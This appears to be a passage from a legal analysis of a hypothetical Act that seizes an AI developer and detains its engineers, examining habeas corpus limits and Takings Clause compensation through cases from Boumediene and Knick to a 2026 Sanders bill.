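An engineer held in Nevada would not need any of this, because the clause plainly applies inside the United States. English courts heard petitions from foreigners long before 1789, so an engineer on a work visa could file too. Moving the secure site to a base abroad would not help the Director much. On the same day as *Boumediene*, the Court held unanimously in *Munaf v. Geren* that two Americans held by US forces in Iraq could file for habeas, though both lost. A foreign engineer held abroad would have to rely on the *Boumediene* factors, and a transfer made to avoid the courts would look like the manipulation Kennedy warned against.

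### What counts as a substitute

Congress may replace habeas with another remedy without suspending the writ, as long as the substitute is adequate and effective. The main precedent is *Swain v. Pressley* (1977), which involved a man convicted of larceny in Washington, D.C. Congress had required such prisoners to challenge their convictions in the city's Superior Court, and barred them from seeking habeas in federal district court unless that remedy proved "inadequate or ineffective". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. Superior Court judges lack life tenure, but the Court presumed them competent to decide these challenges because they already decided constitutional questions in criminal trials.

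In *Boumediene*, Kennedy wrote that any substitute for habeas must give the prisoner a meaningful opportunity to show that the government has misread or misapplied the law, and must allow the court to order release. Prisoners held on an official's order need fuller review than convicted prisoners do, because no judge has yet examined their case. A court reviewing the tribunals had to be able to correct their mistakes, assess the government's evidence and consider new evidence in the prisoner's favor.

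The tribunals' procedures made mistakes likely. A detainee had no lawyer, only a "personal representative" who was not supposed to act as his advocate, and he could not see classified evidence. The tribunal could rely on hearsay, and it presumed that the government's evidence was valid. On review, the D.C. Circuit could ask only whether the tribunal had followed the Defense Department's procedures and whether those procedures were lawful.

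Kennedy was willing to assume that the 2005 law let the D.C. Circuit order release and hear most of the legal arguments. But he found no way for a detainee to present evidence that turned up after the tribunal finished. Mohamed Nechla had asked his tribunal to contact his employer, saying the employer would confirm that he had no link to al-Qaeda. The tribunal agreed that this testimony would be relevant but found the employer unavailable. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the employer could testify, but the D.C. Circuit would have had no power to consider the testimony. Unlike the law in *Swain*, the 2005 and 2006 laws did not keep habeas available as a last resort.

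The hypothetical Act gives the engineers no substitute for habeas. Congress could add one, such as a special detention court with cleared lawyers and closed hearings. *Boumediene* leaves room for that, since it accepted that Congress could send all such cases to one court and that judges should protect secret information. *Swain* gives some support for using judges without life tenure, but the judges in that case were reviewing convictions from their own courts. If the Director instead appointed a panel whose findings bound every later court, the substitute would have the same flaw as the 2005 law.

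### The dissents and what followed

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito, called the 2005 procedures the most generous the country had ever given to foreigners held as enemy combatants. He thought the Court should have waited to see how they worked, because none of the men before it had used the D.C. Circuit's review. He also accused the majority of a catch-22. In his view, no reading could have saved the law, because the majority refused to read it generously on the ground that doing so would restore the habeas process Congress meant to remove.

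The catch-22 argument is good, and the majority never fully answered it. The argument for waiting is weaker. Some of the men had been in custody for six years, and the D.C. Circuit had not decided a single case on the merits, though other detainees had applied for its review more than two years earlier.

Scalia, joined by the same colleagues, argued that the writ had never protected foreigners held abroad. He added that if the history was as unclear as Kennedy said, the Court had no basis for overruling Congress. He predicted that the decision would "almost certainly cause more Americans to be killed". These arguments would not help the government hold an American citizen. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), Scalia had argued that the government must either charge a citizen it suspects of aiding the enemy or persuade Congress to suspend the writ.

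Boumediene's case went back to Judge Richard Leon, who had earlier ruled that the detainees had no rights to enforce. After a hearing in November 2008, Leon found the evidence against five of the six men from Bosnia too weak and ordered their release. Boumediene left for France the following May. Later detainees did worse because from about 2010 the D.C. Circuit made the government's evidence much harder to rebut. Roberts had predicted that the new hearings might resemble the old ones, and for many detainees he was partly right.

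### Limits on what habeas can do

Two later decisions narrow the remedy. In *DHS v. Thuraissigiam* (2020), a border agent had stopped a Sri Lankan man about 25 yards inside the United States, and an asylum officer had decided that he had no credible fear of persecution. The man sought habeas corpus to get a new chance to apply for asylum, but a statute sharply limited what a habeas court could review. The Supreme Court ruled against him, seven to two. Justice Alito, writing for five justices, held that the Suspension Clause protects a way of getting out of unlawful detention, and this man wanted a way to stay in the country. Alito noted that the government was willing to release him by returning him to Sri Lanka.

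*Jones v. Hendrix* (2023) concerned habeas for people already convicted of a crime. Marcus Jones was serving 27 years for possessing a gun as a felon. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that such a conviction requires proof that the defendant knew he was a felon, which prosecutors had not proved at Jones's trial. But Jones had already used the one challenge that the law normally allows, and the Court held, six to three, that he could not use habeas to bring another. Justice Thomas wrote that in 1789 a prisoner could not use the writ to argue that a court with jurisdiction had misread a criminal statute. Burger, writing for three justices in *Swain v. Pressley*, had similarly argued that the clause protects only the writ as the framers understood it.

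Neither case weakens the claim of an engineer whom the Director detains without trial and who seeks release. Ending such detention is the oldest use of the writ, and it would satisfy both Burger's test and Kennedy's. *Thuraissigiam* would matter to a foreign engineer whom the Director released into deportation proceedings, or to anyone who asked the habeas court for their old job back. *Jones* would matter to an engineer who was tried and imprisoned for disobeying an order, because habeas offers much less after a conviction.

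### The Alien Enemies Act cases

A recent test of habeas corpus arose under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". On March 14, 2025, President Trump invoked it against Venezuelans aged 14 or over whom the government considered members of the gang Tren de Aragua. The administration deported hundreds of people under the law, some of them to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador. CBS News found that many of those sent to the prison had no criminal record.

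Several detainees sued in Washington under the Administrative Procedure Act, and Judge James Boasberg blocked removals nationwide. On April 7, in *Trump v. J.G.G.*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to lift his orders. It held that the detainees had to use habeas and file where the government was holding them, which for most meant Texas. But it also held that the government must give each person notice in time to "actually seek habeas relief" before removal. Vladeck argues in *The End of the Alien Enemies* that the Court was wrong to require habeas but made clear that the hearings had to be meaningful.

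Within two weeks of that ruling, detainees in northern Texas learned that the government might be about to remove them from the country. On April 17, a district judge refused to block their removal. They filed an emergency motion at 12:34 a.m. on April 18, appealed that afternoon and went to the Supreme Court the same day. At 12:52 a.m. Eastern time on April 19, the justices ordered the government not to remove any of them. In a fuller opinion in May, *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, the Court held that about 24 hours' notice, with no explanation of how to contest removal, was not enough. Justices Thomas and Alito dissented.

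The courts never settled whether Trump had used the 1798 law properly. A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled in September 2025 that he had not, but the full court set that ruling aside and reheard the case. By then the government was removing the three named detainees under ordinary immigration law, which the Supreme Court had expressly allowed. In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) dismissed the appeal as moot on August 13, 2026, because the court could no longer do anything for the detainees. No judge had certified a class, so the appeal could not continue on anyone else's behalf.

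Vladeck nevertheless counts the litigation as a practical success for the detainees. As far as the public record shows, the government has not removed anyone under the 1798 law since March 15, 2025. But no binding decision prevents this president or a later one from trying again.

Under these cases, each prisoner normally files a separate habeas petition against one custodian, in the district where the prisoner is held. José Padilla, an American citizen in a navy jail in South Carolina, lost two years because his lawyer had filed in New York. If the Director held every engineer at a single site, they would all have to file in that district, so the Director could choose the court by choosing the site. The notice requirement would help the engineers less, because it protects people from removal before they can reach a judge. An engineer already at the site would need a telephone or a relative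 to reach a court, and the habeas statute lets someone else file on a prisoner's behalf.

### Who is in custody

The federal habeas statute covers people "in custody", which can include people outside jail or prison. In *Jones v. Cunningham* (1963), Virginia had paroled a man to live with his aunt and uncle in Georgia, and he needed permission to move house, leave the area or drive a car. The Supreme Court held that he was in custody because he lived under restraints "not shared by the public generally". In 1973 it reached the same conclusion about a man who was free until his jail sentence began but had to appear whenever a court ordered. A person whose sentence has fully expired is not in custody, even if the old conviction could lengthen a future sentence. Lower courts generally say that owing a fine is not custody either.

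An engineer whom guards keep at a secure site is therefore in custody, even if the site has good food and the Director pays a salary.

The case is harder for an engineer whom the Director orders to keep working but who may go home each evening. The government would cite *Wales v. Whitney* (1885), in which the secretary of the navy had placed the navy's former surgeon general under arrest and told him to stay in Washington. The Court found that he was not in custody, since nobody was guarding him and he could walk freely about the city. The engineer would answer that the Court has since become less strict. Draftees have long used habeas to challenge their induction, and in *Strait v. Laird* (1972) the Court let an army reserve officer living at home in California use it to seek a discharge as a conscientious objector.

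Lower courts have faced a similar problem with sex offender registration. Most appeals courts do not treat a duty to register as custody, but in 2019 the Third Circuit held that a Pennsylvania scheme requiring frequent reporting in person was custody. By that standard, if the Director's order requires an engineer to report to a particular building every day, forbids resignation and requires permission to travel, the engineer has a respectable argument for being in custody. An engineer who is only forbidden to work for a competitor probably does not. Anyone not in custody can still bring another kind of suit, or disobey the order and raise the Constitution as a defense.

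The company has no body to bring before a judge, and in 1980 the Seventh Circuit held that a corporation cannot be in custody. Data centers and model weights are property. In 2022 New York's highest court refused habeas even to an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, reasoning that the writ protects human beings. The government does not put the company's owners and managers in custody merely by taking their business.

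### How much of the Act a petition could reach

The company would hope that an engineer's petition could let a judge review the whole Act. A habeas court must be able to review both the reason for a detention and the government's power to detain, so the engineer could challenge clause 3. Clause 6 would not prevent this, because the petition is directed at the jailer and sovereign immunity has never been a defense to it.

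The judge probably would not go on to consider the seizure of the company, because the engineer has strong arguments that do not depend on it. The Act accuses the engineers of no crime and gives them no hearing, and Congress wants to hold them because they are useful. They could argue that this violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and, since they have to work, the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude. A judge who agreed would release them without ruling on clause 1.

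In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the Supreme Court unanimously ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen of Japanese descent whom the government had removed from her home in California and confined in a camp. The government conceded that she was loyal and offered to let her out if she stayed away from the West Coast, but she refused so that her case could continue. It also moved her to Utah, but the Court held that this did not end the jurisdiction of the federal court in California. The justices ordered her release because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized the detention of loyal citizens. They did not decide whether the Constitution would have allowed it. On the same day, in *Korematsu v. United States*, the Court upheld a conviction for disobeying the order that had excluded Japanese Americans from the coast.

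The engineer's best chance of getting a court to consider clause 1 would come from the government's own defense. Suppose the Director argued that the engineers must stay at the site because they know the secrets of weights that now belong to the United States. An engineer could reply that Congress had no power to take the weights, and the judge might have to consider that argument. Even then, the court could only release the engineer, not return the weights. The company would gain a useful precedent, but another court would not have to treat the question as settled, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that someone who was not a party to an earlier case generally cannot use it to stop the United States from arguing the same point again.

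The Director could also prevent any ruling by releasing whichever engineer had sued. Endo's case survived because the government offered to release her only on a condition she would not accept. An unconditional release would probably make the petition moot, as the removals did in *W.M.M.*, unless the engineer could show that the Director was likely to detain them again. Each release would protect the rest of the program but lose one engineer's labor, so if every engineer filed, the Director would soon lose too many to continue.

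### Suspending the writ

Congress could try to close this route by suspending habeas. The Suspension Clause is among the limits on Congress's powers, and the usual view is that only Congress can suspend the writ. President Lincoln suspended it on his own authority in 1861, and when Chief Justice Taney declared this unlawful, Lincoln ignored him. In 1863, Congress passed a statute authorizing Lincoln to suspend the writ. In 1871, it gave President Grant similar power against the Ku Klux Klan, and he suspended the writ in nine counties of South Carolina.

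Congress can suspend the writ only during a rebellion or an invasion, and only when public safety requires it. It also has to do so openly. In *Boumediene* the government did not claim that the 2006 law was a formal suspension, and the justices would not treat it as one. Clause 3 would fail for the same reason. Neither a race with China to build better models nor the fear that a model is dangerous is a rebellion or an invasion in any ordinary sense of the words.

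A government might interpret "invasion" broadly. In May 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, said that the administration was "actively looking at" suspending habeas on the ground that illegal immigration was an invasion. A future Congress might also call the theft of model weights by foreign hackers an invasion. It is unclear whether courts could reject such a claim. Scalia wrote in *Hamdi* that whether the September 11 attacks were an invasion was a question for Congress. Judge James Ho, in a concurrence separate from Elrod's, went further and argued that courts must defer when the president declares an invasion, but that case was about the 1798 law and no other judge joined his opinion. Amy Coney Barrett argued in a 2014 article, before she became a justice, that Congress must itself decide that an invasion or rebellion has occurred and may not leave this to the president.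 On her view, a clause that let the Director suspend the writ when necessary would be invalid.

Judges and scholars disagree about whether a valid suspension makes a detention lawful or only prevents judges from ordering release. Scalia treated suspension as the proper way to hold a suspected citizen without charge, which implies that it makes the detention lawful. Thomas, dissenting separately in *Hamdi*, did not see how suspension could make an unconstitutional detention constitutional, and wrote that it "simply removes a remedy". The 1863 law gives Thomas's view some support. Besides authorizing suspension, it gave officers a defense against suits by former prisoners, which they would have had little need for if suspension had already made the arrests lawful.

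The difference would matter once the suspension ended. If Thomas was right, the engineers could argue that the Director had wronged them all along and seek damages, though they would face serious obstacles. If Scalia was right, they would have no claim for any period that the suspension validly covered. Either way, a suspension would deprive only the engineers of a remedy and would give the United States no additional right to the company's shares or weights.

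## Compensation for seized property

The company's owners would still have lost everything that clause 1 takes even if an engineer won a habeas case and went free. Their main protection is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The government may therefore take an AI developer without its owners' consent if it pays them for it. The "public use" requirement would hardly restrain the government, since in *Kelo v. New London* (2005) the Supreme Court let a city take people's houses for a private redevelopment plan.

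Collecting the money is harder because of sovereign immunity. If the Constitution requires payment but Congress doesn't consent to a suit for it, either the payment requirement or the immunity must override the other. The Supreme Court has never had to decide which, because Congress has consented to such suits since 1887. Clause 6 of the hypothetical Act withdraws that consent.

### The Tucker Act

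In the country's first decades, an owner who wanted money from the United States had to ask Congress for a private law, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent* (2024). Congress created the Court of Claims in 1855, and Klein later sued there over the cotton seized from Wilson. In 1887 Congress passed the Tucker Act, which opened that court to claims based on the Constitution.

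Today the Court of Federal Claims hears owners' claims for compensation. It may decide any non-tort claim against the United States "founded either upon the Constitution" or upon a federal statute, regulation or contract. The owner has six years to sue. A judge with a 15-year term, sitting without a jury, decides whether the government took the property and what it was worth. Either side can appeal to the Federal Circuit. The Treasury pays final judgments from a standing appropriation called the Judgment Fund, so the owner does not have to ask Congress for the money.

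In the Tucker Act, the United States consents to be sued, but a plaintiff must also point to another law that obliges it to pay, such as the Takings Clause. If clause 6 removes that consent, owners of seized property have to argue that the Takings Clause alone is enough to support their claim.

### The case that the right enforces itself

The owners would first cite *Jacobs v. United States* (1933). A federal dam on the Tennessee River made a creek in Alabama flood nearby farms more often. Two of the farms' owners thought the government's offers were too low, sued under the Tucker Act and won. The trial court added 6 percent interest from the day the dam was finished, but the appeals court removed it.

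The Supreme Court restored the interest. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the owners' right came from the Fifth Amendment and that "statutory recognition was not necessary". Just compensation meant the full value of the property as if the government had paid for it on the day of the taking, so it included interest. The United States ordinarily owes no interest unless Congress has agreed to pay it, but here the Court ordered interest that no statute mentioned.

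In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the county had banned building on a church campground after a flood destroyed it. The Court held that if the ban was a taking, the county would have to pay for the time the ban was in force, even if it later repealed it. The US solicitor general had argued that the Constitution does not "of its own force" let a court award money against the government. The Court rejected that argument in a footnote, which is probably the owners' best single authority.

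The latest case in this line is the Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). A Pennsylvania township required owners to open any cemetery on their land to the public during the day, and Rose Mary Knick had a small graveyard on her property. The Court voted five to four to overrule an older decision that would have made her seek payment in state court before bringing a federal claim. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government violates the Takings Clause as soon as it takes property without paying, even if it pays later.

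If Roberts is right, the AI developer's owners would acquire a constitutional right to payment at the moment of seizure that Congress could not repeal. But the plaintiffs in these cases all had permission to sue. Jacobs used the Tucker Act, and the church relied on California law. Knick used a federal civil rights statute to sue a township, which has no sovereign immunity. The cases therefore show that the government owes the money, but not that a court can order the United States to pay without its consent.

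### The case for immunity

The government would rely on *Lynch v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided seven months after *Jacobs*. During the First World War, the United States had sold soldiers insurance against death and disability. In March 1933, Congress tried to save money by repealing "all laws granting or pertaining to" one kind of policy, and the families of two dead soldiers sued for the benefits due under the policies.

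Justice Brandeis wrote that the policies were contracts, that contracts are property, and that the Fifth Amendment did not let Congress cancel them to save money. But he also wrote that Congress may withdraw its consent to suit "at any time", even when the right at stake comes from the Constitution. In his view, Congress could take away every remedy, including any agency hearing, without repudiating the debt, as long as it still recognized that it owed the money. The families could continue their suits because Congress had tried to abolish the debt and had said nothing about lawsuits.

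*Consent to be Sued is Strictly Construed*, part of the Justice Department's manual for its lawyers, still cites *Lynch* for the rule that consent to be sued is a privilege and not a property right. A government lawyer would add that the hypothetical Act does what Brandeis allowed, since clause 4 recognizes the debt and clause 6 removes only the lawsuit.

The owners could answer that these remarks were unnecessary to the result and that their own situation is different. Brandeis quoted an old saying that a nation's contracts bind only its conscience, and someone can consider that risk before buying insurance from the government. The owners of a seized company never chose to trust the government. This is a good reason to treat takings differently from contracts, but Brandeis did not make that distinction, and one of the cases he cited concerned a patent that the government had used without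 permission.

The Supreme Court nearly reached the issue again in *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024). Texas had built a barrier about three feet high along the middle of a highway to keep one side open as an evacuation route. During two storms, the barrier held back water, which flooded the land of Richard DeVillier and more than 120 other owners. No federal statute let them sue a State for the flooding, so they sued directly under the Takings Clause.

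The courts of appeals and state courts disagree about whether an owner can do that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Claims in DeVillier v. Texas Awash in Procedural Matters*. The Supreme Court left the question open in *DeVillier*. Justice Thomas wrote for all nine justices that earlier cases "do not cleanly answer" whether the Clause creates a right to sue, and that *First English* had not addressed it. Texas law gave DeVillier a way to sue, so the Court sent the case back to let him pursue his claim under that law. A ruling for DeVillier would not have decided whether clause 6 is valid, because an owner with a right to sue would still need the government's consent to suit.

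The federal government took part in *DeVillier* to protect its own position. In its brief, the Department of Justice argued that nobody has a constitutional right to a court order requiring the United States to pay. It relied on immunity and on the Appropriations Clause, under which no money may leave the Treasury unless Congress appropriates it. But it also stated that if no compensation is available, the owner "may obtain equitable relief to enjoin the taking". The government's lawyers could hardly oppose both compensation and an injunction for owners harmed by clause 6. If they defeated the compensation claim, the owners would quote this sentence and ask a judge to stop the seizure.

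### Scholars on repeal

Many law professors read *First English* as settling the question in the owners' favor. Thomas Merrill wrote in 2000 that the Court had found in the Takings Clause a "self-executing waiver of state and federal sovereign immunity". Robert Brauneis disagreed, pointing out that the Court has never held this. Brauneis was right about the holdings, and *DeVillier* has since made Merrill's reading harder to defend.

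Seamon (2001), in *The Asymmetry of State Sovereign Immunity*, offers a compromise. He thinks the precedents suggest that the United States would be immune from these claims without the Tucker Act, but he argues that the Due Process Clause and the Takings Clause together require the government to provide a "reasonable, certain and adequate" way to get paid. Congress therefore could not repeal the Tucker Act remedy for takings unless it left an adequate substitute, which would not have to be a court. Under this theory, clause 6 would be unconstitutional if the board in clause 4 were a sham, but it might be constitutional if the board were fair and independent.

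In *Brott v. United States*, Michigan landowners wanted a jury in an ordinary federal court to decide what the government owed them for a recreational trail. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, held that the landowners needed the government's consent to sue, so Congress could send them to the Court of Federal Claims. MSLF (2017), a property-rights legal group, urged the Supreme Court to take the case, warning that the ruling would let Congress evade Article III simply by passing a statute, but the Court declined.

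In *Taking a New Look at Takings Remedies* (2020), lawyers who had supported the landowners repeated their view that an owner could sue without the Tucker Act, then asked what would follow if they were wrong. Law professor Josh Blackman asked on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy what would happen if Congress repealed the Tucker Act. In a later post there, *Is the Takings Clause a "self-executing" waiver of sovereign immunity?*, he had still not reached a firm conclusion.

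The government has a slightly better case than the owners on a money judgment, so the owners would do better to challenge the seizure itself. *Lynch* is the only one of these decisions in which the Court discussed withdrawing consent, and even a court that overrode clause 6 would have no obvious way to make the Treasury pay.

### How repeal endangers the seizure

Courts almost never stop the federal government from taking property, because the owner can get money afterwards and judges do not issue injunctions when money will repair the harm.

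The *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974) show how much the right to sue the government for compensation has protected Congress. After several large railroads in the Northeast and Midwest went bankrupt, Congress planned to transfer their lines to a new company, Conrail, and to pay the railroads mainly in Conrail securities. Creditors said the securities might be worth far less than the lines, and a lower court blocked parts of the plan. The Supreme Court let the plan proceed because the creditors could sue for any shortfall under the Tucker Act. The 1973 law did not mention the Tucker Act, and the justices would not read that omission as repealing the right to sue under it.

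Clause 6 is explicit, so a judge could not save the hypothetical Act in the same way. Roberts wrote in *Knick* that there is no basis for an injunction "as long as an adequate provision for obtaining just compensation exists". Before the 1870s, owners usually had no such provision, and courts gave them their property back. Massachusetts's highest court explained in 1823 that when a law takes land and nobody can sue the public for damages, judges can protect the owner only by declaring the taking void.

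Justices on both sides of *Knick* would probably object to clause 6. Justice Thomas thought the government has no power to take property unless it pays before or at the time of the taking. Justice Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, thought it could pay later if it had a reliable way of doing so. A board whose decisions no court can review would fail Thomas's test and is not obviously reliable enough to meet Kagan's.

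*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) also helps the owners somewhat. Congress had required companies that once mined coal to pay for retired miners' health care, and Eastern, which had moved its coal business to a subsidiary in 1965, received a bill of more than $5 million for one year. Four justices called this a taking. They let Eastern seek an injunction without first suing for money because Congress could not have meant the Treasury to refund every dollar the law collected. Justice Kennedy agreed that the law was invalid, but he relied on the Due Process Clause. He and the four dissenters thought the Takings Clause did not apply to a general duty to pay money. That objection would not apply to the AI developer's claim, since clause 1 takes specific things.

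A judge who accepted this argument would still have to choose which clause to strike down. Striking down clause 1 would let the company keep its weights. If the judge instead struck down clause 6 as it applies to compensation claims, the Tucker Act would apply again, the United States would keep the weights, and the owners would sue for their price. In *Lynch*, Brandeis refused to assume that Congress would have withdrawn the remedy if it had known that the debt was still binding. A judge could similarly suppose that Congress would rather pay for the weights than lose them. Many judges would probably prefer that outcome, which disturbs Congress's plan least. But it requires holding that Congress could not withdraw its consent to be sued, and *Lynch* suggests that it could.

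### A $400 billion difference

Clause 4 raises a separate problem because it makes a board's decision on price final. In *Monongahela Navigation v. United States* (1893), the government wanted a lock and dam that a company had built on a Pennsylvania river. The company had a state franchise to charge boats a toll. Congress authorized the government to condemn the property, which means taking it through a court that sets the price, but ordered that the price exclude the franchise's value. The Supreme Court refused to follow that order. Justice Brewer wrote that Congress may decide what to take, but that the measure of compensation "is a judicial, and not a legislative, question".

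Suppose investors value the AI developer at $600 billion and the board awards $200 billion. The board gives three reasons for the difference.

| Why the board paid less | Deduction | Likely ruling if a court could review it |
|---|---|---|
| The models learned from the public's writing, so the public already owns part of their value | $200 billion | Invalid, because it excludes part of what the owners lost, as in *Monongahela* |
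| Investors are too optimistic about AI | $150 billion | Probably invalid, because courts normally accept the price in an open market |
| The price rose when investors heard that the government wanted the company | $50 billion | Probably valid |

The last deduction has support in *United States v. Cors* (1949), in which the Court did not require payment for the part of a tugboat's price that came from the government's own wartime demand for tugs. If a court accepted only that deduction, the owners should have received $550 billion. They would be owed another $350 billion, plus interest under *Jacobs*. At 5 percent simple interest, a four-year case would add $70 billion, bringing the total owed to $420 billion. A pension fund with 1 percent of the shares would have received $2 billion from the board and could expect $4.2 billion more.

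The owners could not also claim the value of the computers and the weights, because the share price already includes it. They also could not claim what the weights are worth to the United States as a weapon or a lead over China, because courts measure compensation by what the owner has lost, not by what the government has gained.

The government's best defense of clause 4 is that it does not order anyone to ignore part of the property's value, as the statute in *Monongahela* did. Boards can lawfully help set prices. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court accepted a scheme that sent disputes about the value of pesticide data to arbitration first. But as Roberts noted in *Knick*, Monsanto could still sue under the Tucker Act if the arbitrator awarded too little. An unreviewable board could repeat Congress's 1888 mistake of excluding part of the property's value, and no judge could correct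 it.

The government had started the *Monongahela* case, so a court already had jurisdiction over the price. Here, clause 1 transfers the property by statute, and the government never has to file anything. *Monongahela*'s rule that judges decide what compensation is just will therefore help the owners only if some judge can hear them. If Congress deleted the ban on appeals and kept the Tucker Act, clause 4 would be an ordinary and probably valid first step.

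### Which assets count as property

Computers are the clearest case for compensation, because the Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the Takings Clause protects movable goods as fully as land. Shares are also property. It is less certain whether model weights are, because nobody can own a set of numbers the way they can own a warehouse.

The weights probably qualify as a trade secret, meaning valuable information that a business takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that trade secrecy is often their only legal protection. Copyright requires a human author, which the weights lack because a mathematical process produces them, and a patent applicant must describe a specific invention.

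In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to sell its pesticides, and the agency planned to use the data when considering rivals' products and to disclose some of it. A statute had promised secrecy for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, so breaking that promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew then what the agency might do with the data.

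A developer that has published its weights therefore has no secret for the government to take, though it still owns its computers. *Monsanto* also suggests a cheaper way for Congress to get the weights. Congress could require every developer to deposit a copy before selling a model, make no promise to keep the copies secret, and use them later. Musser reports that some scholars think this would defeat a takings claim, while others think the government may not demand property as a condition of a license. *Horne* supports the second view, since the Court there said that selling raisins is not a special privilege for which growers must give up property. The Court distinguished pesticides because they are dangerous, and the government would argue that advanced AI models are more like pesticides than raisins.

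Patents may fall outside the Takings Clause. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government uses their inventions. They rely instead on a separate statute in which Congress consents to pay for that use. Clause 6 would withdraw that consent as well.

The company does not own its engineers, so they could resign on the day of the seizure. If most of the $600 billion reflected the models they might build next, the government would then have paid for work it never received. This risk gives the government a practical reason for clauses 2 and 3, but it does not reduce the price, because the owners lost shares that investors were willing to buy despite that risk.

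Emergencies can also excuse the government from paying. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court held that the government owed nothing for oil facilities in Manila that the US Army had destroyed as Japanese troops approached. That ruling could cover weights that officials erased to stop an imminent theft, but it would be much harder to apply to weights that the United States kept and used.

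### Control without ownership

Congress might drop clause 1 and keep clause 2. The shareholders would still own the company, but a federal Director would run it. Whether the government owes the shareholders compensation would then depend on how much control the Director has.

The main precedent for payment is *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951). In May 1943, the United States seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. Pewee's managers stayed and did much the same work, but officials had them fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!" The government left that October, and Pewee sued for its losses. Every justice agreed that the government had taken the mine, even though it had never claimed to own it and had kept the managers on.

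The justices disagreed about how much the government owed. Justice Black, writing for four, thought that a government that runs a business must bear all its operating losses, as any other operator would. Justice Reed, whose vote decided the case, would have paid only for losses that the government's own orders had caused. Pewee recovered the $2,241 that a wartime pay ruling had cost it. If the AI developer lost $10 billion during a year under the Director, $3 billion of it because the Director made it serve federal agencies for free, Black would have awarded $10 billion and Reed $3 billion.

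During World War II, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would mine copper and other metals instead. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court denied the mine owners compensation. It found no taking because the government had only ordered the owners to stop mining and had not occupied or used the mines.

An order to pause training a new model resembles the order to the gold mines. A judge would probably weigh it under the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which considers how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win under that test. An order to sell the government computing time at the market price would also be hard to challenge, since the company could prove little loss.

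Clause 2 goes much further because it puts no limit on the Director's orders. The Director could choose which models the company trains and who may use them, which is close to what the government did at Pewee's mine. The government would reply that it never took formal possession. If the Director's staff moved into the data center, the owners could also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Court found a taking because California let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year.

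### The Sanders proposal

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on June 18, 2026, is the nearest real proposal to clause 1, and it would pay the owners nothing. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the bill would impose a "one-time 50% tax" on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares that a public fund would hold. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. His office estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

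Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI. AI here includes data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. A company that did not hand over its shares would still owe them, plus a $1 million penalty.

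Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, often without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, replied in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, which The Volokh Conspiracy published before the bill's text came out. He pointed out that nearly every product depends on earlier knowledge, so the same reasoning would let the government confiscate a house or a refrigerator. In his view, a person whose work a company has used illegally should sue for damages.

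Somin argues that taking half a company's stock is a taking under the Constitution, even if Congress calls it a tax. He concedes that the line between the two can be unclear. But Sanders wants control as well as revenue, and control over property is one of the main rights of ownership. If calling something a tax were enough, Somin argues, Congress could take over a house by imposing a tax that the owner must pay by giving up the right to decide how to use it.

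A defender of the bill could answer that the Supreme Court does not treat taxes as takings, even heavy ones. The federal estate tax already collects up to 40 percent of a large fortune, including shares. The defender could add that if Congress can tax an AI company an amount of cash equal to half its value, accepting shares instead harms the owners no more, and may harm them less because the company need not sell anything to raise the money. A company also does not own the shares its investors hold, so it would probably have to issue new ones to the fund, and no investor would have to surrender a share.

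This is a serious reply, but *Horne* weakens it. A federal program to support raisin prices required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year. The government could have limited how many raisins they sold instead, which might have cost them as much. The Court still found a taking, because the Constitution restricts the government's means as well as its goals. A judge could likewise hold that Congress may demand cash but not half the votes in a company. New shares would not entirely avoid the problem, since they would transfer half of every investor's stake to the fund.

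The cash version might not be lawful either. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the States by population, an absurd requirement for an industry concentrated in a few States. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court left open whether a tax on holding property is direct. The bill's drafters could describe their tax as one on doing AI business, which would not have to be divided by population. Somin has the stronger argument about the combination of half the equity, voting control and no payment, but no court has considered a tax like this one.

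The label could still greatly affect when a company can sue. The 1867 law against suits to stop the collection of a tax generally applies to anything Congress calls a tax. On the same day in 1922, the Supreme Court held that a federal "tax" on companies that employed children was really an unconstitutional penalty and that a company could not sue to stop its collection. If courts applied that rule to the Sanders bill, an AI company would have to hand over the shares before suing for their return, and the commission would vote the shares in the meantime.

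## Suing officials to stop a seizure or recover property

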